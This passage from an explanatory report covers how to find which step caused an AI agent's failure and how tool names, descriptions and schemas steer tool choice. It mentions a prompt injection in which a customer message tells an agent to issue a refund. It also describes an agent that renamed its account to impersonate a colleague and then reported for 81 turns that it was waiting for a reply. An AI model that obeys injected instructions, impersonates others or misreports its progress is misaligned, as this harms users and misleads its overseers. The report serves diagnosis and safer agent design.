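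Finally, she needs a model that can handle the volume of log entries. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. A small shop may not have the hardware, but it could hire a forensic firm that does. Either way, it can test the model by planting twenty wrong refunds in a copy of last month's log and counting how many the model finds.

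## Finding the step that caused a failure

After a model picks twenty wrong refunds out of a month's log, the shop still needs to know which step of each run to fix. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying, from the record of a failed run, the step that caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. The best software now identifies the right step in about half the runs on the best-known test, but in under a quarter of the long ones. An engineer can also test a suspected step by running the agent again from that point.

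### The step that acts and the step that decides

Suppose the shop divides its work between two agents. A service agent talks to customers and looks up orders, and a payments agent issues refunds. Maria's case then has four steps:

1. The service agent searches for the surname Lopez and gets two orders.
2. It sends the payments agent a message: refund order 4417, 89 dollars, lamp arrived broken.
3. The payments agent calls `issue_refund` for order 4417.
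4. The service agent emails Maria.

Searching the log for the harmful call leads to step 3, where the money moved. But the payments agent only carried out the request in the message. The service agent had already chosen the wrong order at step 2, so new instructions for the payments agent might not prevent the same mistake with the next customer called Lopez. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a similar example in which a customer's message contains an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply in one step and calls the refund tool in the next, and Shah considers it a category error to blame the call.

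The visible damage can also come long after the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's later attempts to recover also failed. A method that scores each step separately tends to identify the failed retries as the cause, because they look worse than a plausible click. The researchers call this downstream contamination.

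In some failed runs, no step is obviously the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### How often software finds the step

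*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for finding the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled by hand with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that a program assembled and average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and average 51.6 steps. The best early results were 53.5 percent accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2 percent in identifying the step. On a nine-step run, a random guess would find the step 11 percent of the time.

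The 14 percent figure that Shah and others still quote is out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on the whole benchmark so far, 52.7 percent, using GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used for its investigation. In this method, a model works out which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It marks events that may break the task's requirements, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and then chooses the step it judges to have caused the failure. In one run, DeFA correctly chose step 16, where an agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in a ranking that another agent had retrieved at step 12. The resulting wrong count appeared at step 19.

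Simply giving GLM-5.2 the whole log and asking for the step that caused the failure worked much less well. It named the exact step in 17.9 percent of runs but came within one step in 46.7 percent. The near misses look more like miscounting than misunderstanding, which may partly explain the weaker result. They matter little to an engineer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway.

Long runs are a bigger problem. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods and compared them with their own, which starts from the final result and follows the handoffs between agents backwards, so that the model reads mainly the steps that contributed. Their method scored 46.7 percent on Who&When and used about 7,100 tokens per run, while the others used between 8,200 and 141,200 with the same model. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs with an average of 156 steps, it scored 23.6 percent, the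 best result, but its predictions were on average 35 steps away from the labelled step. Part of the drop may be because the models saw the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA. One older method used 950,000 tokens per run on LongRCA and found the step 7.6 percent of the time.

A stronger model does not reliably help. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA scored 46.2 percent on Who&When, slightly less than with the small model GLM-5.3-Flash. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several frontier models directly which step caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the shorter runs, with 52.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the longer ones, with 39.3 percent, ahead of the newer Opus 5.

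Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states of small open-weight models. For one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a probe found the step in 48 percent of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models contain information that does not appear in their answers. This is plausible, but the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not, so some of the probe's advantage may come from learning how these annotators label.

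Accuracy also depends on where the failures came from. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.9 percent accuracy on Who&When Pro, a set of 6,257 runs in which researchers had deliberately inserted an error. On 218 runs that failed on their own, the same method found the step 27.1 percent of the time. The method ranks steps by the words and short strings of characters they contain, without using a language model, so its success on Who&When Pro suggests that inserted errors leave recognizable wording behind. It also had far more examples to learn from in that set. A risk owner who hears that a product finds 90 percent of faulty steps should ask whether the errors were inserted deliberately. The same doubt applies to the twenty wrong refunds that the shop might plant in its own log.

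### What the trace has to contain

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that for at least 21 percent of its runs, developers cannot reliably find the cause from such a log. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Software between the agents and the model copied every request and reply. The researchers then gave an analysis agent different parts of the record:

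| What the analysis agent had | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

The gain of up to 76.5 percent that other papers cite is the relative increase in accuracy from 17 to 30 percent, or 13 percentage points. This is a strong reason to save inputs, but a method that is wrong 70 percent of the time cannot settle who was responsible. Being able to rerun steps added about seven correct answers in 220 runs, too few to show much. Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, the analysis was right 52 percent of the time when the decisive step was in the last third of the run, and 8 percent of the time when it was in the first third.

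Even a trace that clearly shows a failure may not show where it began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests this with artificial runs in which a chain of components has to update a particular record, such as an order. In the faulty runs, one component picks a reference to a different record. The reference is valid, so nothing fails yet. Several steps later, another component looks up that reference and updates the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. Marco's refund is similar because 4417 is a real order.

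With the full trace, five models noticed almost every failure. The share of faulty runs in which they found the origin ranged from 33.8 percent (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97.2 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5). Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to fields with a direct equivalent in generic OpenTelemetry. The models still noticed nearly every failure, but none found the origin more than 0.5 percent of the time. In 99 percent of cases they named the later step that updated the wrong record. A real OpenTelemetry trace with content capture switched on would contain more than these fields, so the result is a reason to be wary of default settings rather than the format.

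The content of each component's choice mattered most. When Zhu and Pu removed only that content, accuracy fell to zero for all five models. Removing tool inputs and changes of state left accuracy unchanged or higher for four of the models, perhaps because these details draw attention to later steps. In the two-agent refund, the equivalent content is the message at step 2.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs with different origins but identical traces. The correct answer for these, which the instructions allowed, is that the evidence is insufficient. When the traces were sparse, no model named an origin. When they were detailed, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Telling the models to rule out other origins before naming one reduced the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 13.9 percent for Sol, but had no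 effect on the other two. Anyone who uses a model for this work should test it on a few cases with insufficient evidence before trusting its answers on real ones.

### Checking each step against constraints

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) breaks the search into many small checks. A model reads the tool schemas, any company policy and the run so far, and writes constraints, each with a condition for when it applies and a test that a step can pass or fail. In one retail run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. A generated constraint counted the options in the tool's response and exposed the error. Code evaluates the simpler constraints, and a model evaluates the others. A judge model then reads the violations and the evidence for each, and picks the critical step.

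At the shop, the rule that customers can be refunded only for their own orders would catch the refund for order 4417. A weaker rule, that the order number must appear in the lookup result, would allow it.

The researchers tested the method on 170 failed runs from 11 settings. In retail conversations, the list of violations raised the judge's accuracy from 29.9 to 42.7 percent. Accuracy rose less for Magentic-One, from 32.6 to 36.4 percent with the help of a checklist of failure types. The difference may be partly because retail had a written policy to derive constraints from and Magentic-One did not. This is encouraging for a shop with clear refund rules. The cheaper version of the method cost 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone. Human annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run.

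A real violation can be only a symptom of an earlier error. In one run, the agent in charge wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and made plans that relied on it. AgentRx focused instead on a safety filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51.

All these methods try to explain a single run, whereas older explanation methods are better at finding patterns across many runs. Two widely used ones, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Chaduvula and colleagues found that they ranked features consistently on an ordinary classification task, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. For agents, the features were behaviours such as correct tool use or recovery from errors. The methods could indicate which behaviours went with success across many runs, but they could not reliably identify which constraint an agent had broken in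 a particular run. A judge model that checked each trace against a fixed list of behaviours could do that. The shop might learn from SHAP or LIME that refunds go wrong more often when a lookup returns several orders. This would be a good reason to change the lookup tool, but it would not establish what went wrong in Maria's case.

### Why annotators disagree

All the accuracy figures depend on human labels, and people often choose different steps as the faulty ones. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 logs, and the experts differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. One cause is that experts have different ideas of a good approach. If an agent starts with code, an expert who expects it to search the web first will see a mistake in the opening step, but an expert who is happy for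 it to start with code will not.

Agreement is higher when annotators share detailed instructions. Barke and colleagues report 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, for 30 runs. Chen and colleagues report 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent on a similar scale. But each team's instructions contain its own definition of the decisive step, and these definitions can give different answers for the same run:

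| Benchmark | Decisive step | In Maria's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | Earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed | Step 2, or step 1 if a search by surname alone counts as an error |
| AgentRx | Earliest failure from which the agent does not recover | Step 2, since no later step corrects it |
| TraceElephant | Point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking account of who had to catch mistakes | Step 3 if the payments agent had to check the order's owner, otherwise step 2 |

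Researchers who re-examined Who&When have placed the origin of some failures later than the labelled step and others earlier. Barke and colleagues found a run in which the agents recovered from the labelled error and failed later because of an invented file path. Wang and colleagues, who described the Alex Turner run, had Claude models reread 88 of the benchmark's runs, and the models placed the origin of the failure before the labelled step in 37 of them. Wang and colleagues also searched the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built team had crashed when the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A label that gives only an agent and a step cannot record this kind of failure, and correcting the named agent would not fix the software fault.

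When a benchmark accepts only one answer per run, a reasonable choice can count as wrong. Suppose experts agree on a single step in 40 percent of runs and split evenly between two steps in the rest. An ideal analyst who always named one of the defensible steps would score 40 + 60/2 = 70 percent. Compared with that maximum, 52.7 percent looks fairly good. In and colleagues go further and attribute the low scores largely to the benchmarks. They probably overstate the benchmarks' share, because differences of opinion alone are unlikely to account for an average miss of 35 steps. But their practical advice is sound. They suggest asking several times, preferably with different models, and collecting the candidate steps with the reasons for each, so that the engineer has a short list to test.

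### Testing a step by replay

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, tests a step by changing it and observing whether the outcome changes. It represents a run as

τ = [s<sub>0</sub>, (a<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>), …, (a<sub>n</sub>, o<sub>n</sub>), y]

where s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, a<sub>k</sub> the model's action at step *k*, o<sub>k</sub> the result that comes back, and *y* a score for the outcome between 0 and 1. The model draws each action from probabilities that depend on s<sub>k</sub>, everything it receives at that step. This makes the run a structural causal model, in which every variable has a mechanism that produces it from earlier ones. A researcher can therefore set one variable by hand and let the mechanisms produce the rest. The user decides how to score *y*. For the shop, *y* could be 1 if the refund goes to the wrong person and 0 otherwise. Shah prefers a fixed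 rule like this to a judge model, which would add errors of its own.

The software can intervene by drawing the action again from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the context, or switching to another model from that step onward. The agent then continues to the end by itself. Because the agent may act differently each time, the software repeats the replay many times and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original run.

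Here are invented results for the two-agent refund, with 100 replays from each step. Each replay keeps the earlier steps unchanged, and the agents generate new versions of the chosen step and everything after it.

| First step drawn again | Wrong refunds in 100 replays | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Search | 22 | 15–31% |
| 2. Choice of order | 30 | 22–40% |
| 3. Refund call | 100 | 96–100% |
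| 4. Email | 100 | 96–100% |

The search appears to matter most, since replaying from that step prevents 78 wrong refunds in 100. But those replays also let the service agent choose the order again, which could account for most of the benefit. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In this example it is step 2, the message after which the payments agent refunds Marco every time.

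The replays also help the head of customer operations judge the risk. When the service agent has the same information it had for Marco's refund, it picks the wrong order about three times in ten, so the mistake is not rare.

### When two steps share the blame

The point of commitment is always a single step, but some failures need two. Suppose the shop adds a checking agent that compares the order with the customer's name before payment. The service agent picks the wrong order 30 percent of the time, and the checking agent approves a wrong order 30 percent of the time. In the failed run, both went wrong. An engineer can hold either step as it was and draw the other again:

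| Held as in the failed run | Rate of wrong refunds |
| --- | --- |
| Neither step | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Choice only | 0.30 |
| Check only | 0.30 |
| Both steps | 1.00 |

Together, the two steps raised the rate from 0.09 to 1.00, a total effect of 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would wrongly attribute the failure to the check alone, because it came last. Adding up the effects of separate replays would count part of the effect twice. Replays from the choice onward reduce the rate by 0.91 and replays from the check reduce it by 0.70, for a sum of 1.61.

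The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. If the choice comes first, it raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.21. If it comes second, it raises the rate from 0.30 to 1.00, a contribution of 0.70. The average is

φ = (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The check gets the same value, and the two add up to 0.91.

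Shah tested the software on an artificial system with this structure, plus a third step that had no influence. The exact total was 0.91, as in the refund example. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third, with a sum of 0.909. In another artificial system, the point-of-commitment rule found the one pivotal step out of three. These tests show that the estimates are correct when the right answer is known, but not how well the method works on a real agent over fifty steps.

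Shapley values take a lot of computation for long runs. A run with 20 steps has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations of steps to hold, so the software samples orderings of the steps at random, up to a fixed limit. Some combinations also make little sense. If the service agent now chooses order 4471 but the engineer holds the payments agent's original call, the payments agent refunds order 4417 with no reason to.

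### What a replay needs

To replay a step, the engineer needs its exact context, which OpenTelemetry traces leave out by default. If that context includes encrypted reasoning that can be used only from the original account, an outside auditor might need the shop to run the replay.

The replay must also use the same model version, because a newer one may behave differently. Providers update and retire models, so the shop should record the exact version and run any replays it needs before the provider withdraws it.

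Replays have to use simulated tools, because with the real ones, 30 of the 100 replays from step 2 would send Marco another 89 dollars. Shah used simulated tools with reproducible results and left tools with real side effects out of scope. A recording of the original results is not always enough to simulate a tool. In a replay from step 1, the service agent may search for "Maria Lopez", which it never did in the original run, so the recording has no result to return. To simulate that search, the shop would need a copy of its order records from before the refund.

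Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Shah notes that hosted models still vary when it is set to zero, and that some current ones may not accept that setting. The software therefore reports how often an unchanged replay reproduces the original action. A local model with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, reproduced it exactly.

Because some variation remains, an engineer needs many replays to measure the effect of a change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in wrong refunds from 30 to 20 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the engineer needs about 290 replays with the change and 290 without it. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the agent picks the wrong order once in 200 attempts, there is a 61 percent chance that 100 replays will not reproduce the mistake. Running hundreds of replays is practical for a short refund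 conversation, but for a coding agent that processes 10 million tokens in a run, 290 full replays would take about 3 billion tokens.

### Which inputs mattered

Once replay works, the shop can test the three explanations for order 4417: its place at the top of the list, a sample order with a similar number in the instructions, or an unlucky draw. Suppose 100 replays of step 2 with each change give these results:

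| Change to the context | Wrong refunds in 100 replays |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30 |
| Orders listed the other way round | 4 |
| Sample order deleted | 28 |

The order of the list clearly matters. The sample order has little or no effect, since a difference of two in 100 is well within chance. An unlucky draw played a part, because the agent usually gets it right, but it doesn't fully explain the failure when 30 percent of draws are unlucky.

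An engineer could hardly have learned this by reading the transcript. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) compared reading with replay, using an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. For each of 23,322 observations from 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted one document that the agent had read and reran the rest of the search to measure the effect. They also measured how much each document helped a model that saw only the document and the question. The correlation between the two measures was −0.026, which is practically zero.

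One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't mention her party. The agent used her name in its next search and found the answer. About 36 percent of the documents similarly helped the search but didn't help a model that read them alone. Some of these effects may be noise, because even a tiny improvement counted, and the results come from a single small model. They still suggest that an investigator should be slow to dismiss a tool result that looks irrelevant.

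Replay can therefore show which inputs changed the agent's choice, but not how the model used them. The service agent may take the first order with a matching surname, or it may also compare first names but give them so little weight that the order's position in the list often determines the choice. Either would produce the drop from 30 to 4. Making first names more prominent in the lookup result might help in the second case but would not in the first. The shop can try that change and count again, which may be all it needs for this fault. But each new test only links another input to an outcome. To find out what the model computes in between, researchers have to intervene on its hidden states.

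## How names, descriptions and parameters change which tool is chosen

In Maria's case the agent had only one refund tool, so it could pick the wrong order but not the wrong tool. Many agents have several tools that do nearly the same thing. Suppose the shop connects its agent to two MCP servers. The payments team's server has `issue_refund`, which holds any refund above 200 dollars until a manager approves it. The payment company's own server has `create_refund`, which pays at once. A manager reviews a large refund only if the model picks `issue_refund`, but the model is given only each tool's metadata (server name, tool name, description and parameter schema), not the code that holds refunds for approval.

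To measure how metadata affects which tool a model chooses, researchers have given models the same requests many times with small changes to the tool list. Some of the effects are very large, and they can come from details a developer would consider trivial, such as the name of one parameter.

### Changing one field at a time

The most careful comparison is by Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*. They began with metadata for 367,174 MCP tools and found that tools with the same job often share a name but take different parameters. The 169 records named `send_email`, for instance, had 78 different sets of parameters. To find out whether such differences affect the choice, they built groups of tools that were identical except in one of the four metadata fields. For the parameter schema, they compared these forms:

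| Task | More common form | Less common form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send an email | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` |
| Get the weather | `location` | `input` |
| Report an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub | Four separate fields | One dictionary, `params_dict` |
| Place an order | Three separate fields | One object containing the three fields |
| Propose a code change on GitHub | `owner` and `repo` | One field, `repository` |

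They also compared a common and a less common server name, a common and a less common tool name, and a brief description with one that explained the parameters.

The five models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. In each trial, a model received one of 50 requests for the task and two, three or five candidate tools. The researchers rotated the candidates so that each appeared in every position equally often. With three tools, this gave 300 trials for each combination of model, task and field. All the candidates could do the job, so no choice was wrong. The researchers recorded which tool the model called but did not run it.

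### From a coefficient to a share

To separate the effect of the metadata from that of position, Li and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choices between several options. It gives each tool a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

Pr(Y = i) = exp(βx<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(βx<sub>j</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>)

Y is the position of the tool the model picks. x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the tool in position *i* has the more common form of the field (or the fuller description), and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β measures how much that form or description adds to a tool's score, and γ<sub>i</sub> measures how much position *i* adds compared with the last position.

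For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the email task, β for the parameter schema was 4.56. If one tool of three has the common schema and position makes no difference, its expected share is

e<sup>4.56</sup> / (e<sup>4.56</sup> + 1 + 1) = 95.6 / 97.6 ≈ 0.98

Without any effect of the schema, the share would be 33 percent.

Position can hide a weaker preference. If first place added 2 to a tool's score (an invented figure), the share of a tool with the common schema would fall only from 98 to 92 percent when it was in last place. Gemini's coefficient for descriptions on the same task was 0.55, which gives the tool with the fuller description a share of 46 percent if position has no effect. With the same bonus for first place, that tool's share would fall to 17 percent in last place, even though the model still slightly prefers its description.

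The formula has no finite β that fits completely one-sided choices. This happened with Gemini and Qwen, which picked a tool with separate fields in every trial of the GitHub issue task with three candidates. Some very large coefficients, such as 16.23 for GPT on that task, come from choices that were almost as one-sided, so their exact size means little.

### Parameters had the largest effects

With three candidates, Li and colleagues obtained 28 finite coefficients for the parameter schema. They could distinguish 23 of these from zero, and 22 of the 23 favoured the common form. The median of the 23 was 3.82, which corresponds to a share of 96 percent in the setting above. The equivalent median for server names was 1.48, or 69 percent, and tool names rarely made a difference.

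Tests with two email tools show how much a single parameter name can do. One tool kept the names `to`, `subject` and `body`, and the other had one change:

| Change | Share of trials in which the models chose the changed tool |
| --- | --- |
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1–10% |
| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35–51% |
| `body` becomes `text` | 46–55% |
| `to` becomes `recipient_id`, and both tools describe their fields in the same words | 40–50% |

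The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so a parameter name does not have to match the user's wording. Li and colleagues think the models chose the tool less often with `recipient_id` because the name suggests an internal identifier, whereas the requests contained email addresses. This is an inference from the models' choices, but it fits the last row, where a plain description of the field reversed most of the drop in selection.

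If this is right, the models' choices were fairly sensible. The researchers knew that `recipient_id` accepted an email address, but the models did not have that information. The schema for `params_dict` did not list the dictionary's fields, so a model that chose it would have had to guess them. Part of the schema effect is therefore probably the models avoiding tools that are harder to call correctly, and it would be a little unfair to call that part bias.

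The preference for separate fields also depended on the wording of the request. It weakened in all five models when the request gave a repository as a single path, such as "cedar-labs/web-dashboard", instead of naming the owner and the repository separately. In Qwen it reversed, from 6.05 to −1.01.

### When only one tool can do the job

In another test, one of two email tools had an extra field for copying in a second person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose this tool about half the time and mostly took whichever tool was listed first. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

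The result was worse when the researchers also gave the `to` parameter an unclear name, `recipient_id`, in the tool that could send copies. GPT, Claude and DeepSeek then chose that tool in only 53 to 67 percent of trials. In the rest, they called a tool that could not do what the user had asked, so a preference that had been harmless now caused errors.

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave eight models lists of tools that included plausible but unsuitable ones, each of which had one specific flaw. Some of these tools required a parameter that the model could not supply, such as an access key. The six models accessed through hosted services called such a tool in an average of 0.8 percent of the tasks where it was present, while the two small open-weight models did so in 24.5 and 29.2 percent. The hosted models did worse with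 tools whose descriptions exaggerated their abilities, calling them in 21.6 percent of tasks. For example, when asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` although the ordinary converter would have been enough.

Current hosted models seem good at checking whether they can fill in a tool's parameters, but less good at judging the claims in its description. Neither skill would help a model choose between the shop's two refund tools, because a customer who wants 340 dollars back won't ask for a manager's approval, and both tools accept an order number and an amount.

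The shop can at least state limits clearly. In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) gave models pairs of tools in which only one could handle the request, such as two email services with limits of 500 and 3 recipients. The small model GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 49 percent of trials when the limits were in prose next to promotional text, and in 88 percent when they were in separate fields without promotional text. The change made less difference for the larger GPT-5.4-mini.

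### The rest of the list matters too

Longer descriptions that explain the parameters generally made a tool more likely to be chosen. For the email task, however, Li and colleagues found that Gemini's preference depended on how many of the three candidate tools had the longer description. When one had it, Gemini strongly preferred that tool (coefficient 3.50). When two had it, Gemini preferred the tool with the brief description (−1.83). In both cases it favoured the tool whose description differed from the other two. The pooled coefficient of 0.55 averages over these opposite results.

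Gemini's choices also conflicted with the statistical model. In a conditional logit model with a fixed β, the odds of choosing one tool over another depend only on those two tools, whatever else is in the list. At the shop, adding a third refund tool could change how often the agent picks `issue_refund` over `create_refund`, even if neither of those tools changes.

Position affected the choice most when the tools differed only in name. On the GitHub issue task with three differently named tools, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen chose the first tool in 79 to 96 percent of trials. With two tools for placing an order, all five models chose the first in at least 92 percent of trials.

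Position preference varies between models, and even between studies of the same model. Wang also gave models pairs of identical tools, and two small GPT-5.4 models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral descriptions in only 21 percent of trials. But in Li and colleagues' two-tool order task, Sonnet 4.6 always picked the first tool when only names or descriptions differed. The two studies used different instructions and tools, and neither explains the reversal. A company therefore can't assume that a model's published position preference holds for its own agent.

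Position matters less when the tools are clearly different. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), small open-weight models chose from lists of 15 tools and showed no consistent preference for tools at the beginning or end. Li and colleagues also ran a version of the email task in which two tools differed in all four metadata fields, as real tools often do. The parameter schema had the largest coefficient for four of the five models, and position had a smaller effect than the schema for the four models with precise estimates.

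### Earlier results on older models

Two studies from 2025 had already found that metadata strongly affects which tool a model chooses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one, without changing what the tool did. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B could use the edited copy more than ten times as much as the unedited one. Order also mattered. When the two copies were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent.

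The study's main argument does not depend on these old models. A tool's author can write any description, and nothing in the protocol ensures that it matches what the tool does. Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording can solve this problem, and suggest giving models reliable information about each tool's past performance.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied real interfaces from an online marketplace. They assembled ten groups of five that did the same job, such as weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Their measure of bias compares a model's choices with an even split:

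δ = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> |P<sub>i</sub> − 1/K|

K is the number of tools, and P<sub>i</sub> is the share of requests that go to tool *i*. If one of five tools gets 60 percent of the requests and the others get 10 percent each, δ is 0.4, because 40 percent of the requests would have to move to make the split even. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.38 on the average of their bias toward particular tools and their bias toward particular positions.

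Blankenstein and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description matched the requests. Scrambling descriptions changed the choices a lot, and scrambling the parameter information changed them least. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the experiments differed. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the text that described the parameters, while Li and colleagues changed the parameter names and structure. The older experiment also used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

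The best linear model explained less than 40 percent of the variation in popularity, even with seven features of each tool, including its age and the length of its description. Training may explain some of the rest. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model further on text about one of the tools, that tool's share of selections rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent. A record of the tool list would not show this kind of preference.

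### What an average says about one call

Because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same, these experiments show what causes a model's average behaviour to change over many trials. They don't show whether the schema changed the choice of tool in a particular case, which is what a risk owner investigating a single refund needs to know.

In Claude's email result, the tool with the common schema gets 98 of every 100 requests when the other two have the less common one. If all three had the less common schema, each would get about 33, again ignoring position. Assuming that the common schema never stops the model from choosing a tool it would otherwise have chosen, 33 of the 98 calls would have gone to this tool anyway, and the schema caused the other 65. So the chance that the schema caused any one of these calls is about two in three, even with an effect this large. The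 totals don't identify which calls the schema caused, but an engineer who has the saved context can learn more about a call by replaying it with a different schema.

The averages are still useful for prevention, which doesn't require knowing why the agent made any single call. If the payments team plans to group the parameters of `issue_refund` into one object, the head of customer operations has good reason to worry that the agent will start choosing `create_refund` more often, and to ask for a test first.

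She should be careful about applying Li and colleagues' exact numbers to her own agent, because they used single English requests written by another model, without the long history of a real run. They also turned off the models' written reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini. An agent that reasons at length before each call may compare tools more carefully, but the older studies give some reason to doubt this. Blankenstein and colleagues asked their models for a short chain of thought and still found substantial bias. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive of ten models to one type of edit.

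### What the shop has to log

To investigate why the agent used `create_refund` on a particular day, an engineer needs the tool list exactly as the model received it. The model's choice depends on the alternatives as well as the definition of the chosen tool, so the record has to include every tool on offer, in the original order, with full descriptions and parameter schemas. It should also preserve the names as the model received them, since applications often join the server name and the tool name into one.

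OpenTelemetry traces leave out tool definitions by default, and an engineer cannot reliably retrieve them from the server afterwards. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's July specification, allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to vary with the caller's permissions. The specification recommends that servers return tools in a stable order but does not require it. An application that uses several servers must also choose which server's tools to list first.

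In the specification, a tool definition has no field for a version number. If the payments team renamed a parameter of `issue_refund` on Tuesday, Monday's and Wednesday's logs would show the same tool name. Even a log of the server's current list might differ from what the model received, because applications may keep a copy of an earlier list. Model Context Protocol describes the stated lifetime of such a copy as an estimate and allows the server to change the list before that lifetime ends. The shop should therefore save the tool definitions its software sent to the model, not the ones the server was offering at the time.

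Saving the tool list need not take much space. If the shop has 2,000 conversations a day with four model calls each, and its tool list is 5,000 tokens long, saving the list with every call would add 40 million tokens a day. Instead, the software can compute a hash of the list, save the full text once for each new hash, and attach only the hash to each call. It should hash the list exactly as sent, because if it sorted the tools first, lists with the same tools in different orders would have the same hash.

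An engineer can also treat a new hash as a warning and check whether the agent has begun using its refund tools in different proportions. Before the new list reaches customers, the engineer can run a set of typical requests with the tools in several orders.

The same record should include the model version, the setting for written reasoning and the developer's instructions. Blankenstein and colleagues traced oddly variable results from DeepSeek to an unannounced update. They had received it because the model name they used always pointed to the latest version. They also found that rewording the instructions changed which tools GPT-3.5 tended to choose.

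When tools are interchangeable, the shop can take the final choice away from the model. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle a request, and then ordinary software picked one at random. This cut the bias score from 0.38 to 0.09. It would also let an investigator fully explain that last step, because the software can log its random draw. The two refund tools are not interchangeable, since only one of them asks a manager. The shop should remove `create_refund` from the agent's list, or have the payment company's server refuse large refunds that lack an approval.

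## Whether the reasoning written before a call explains it

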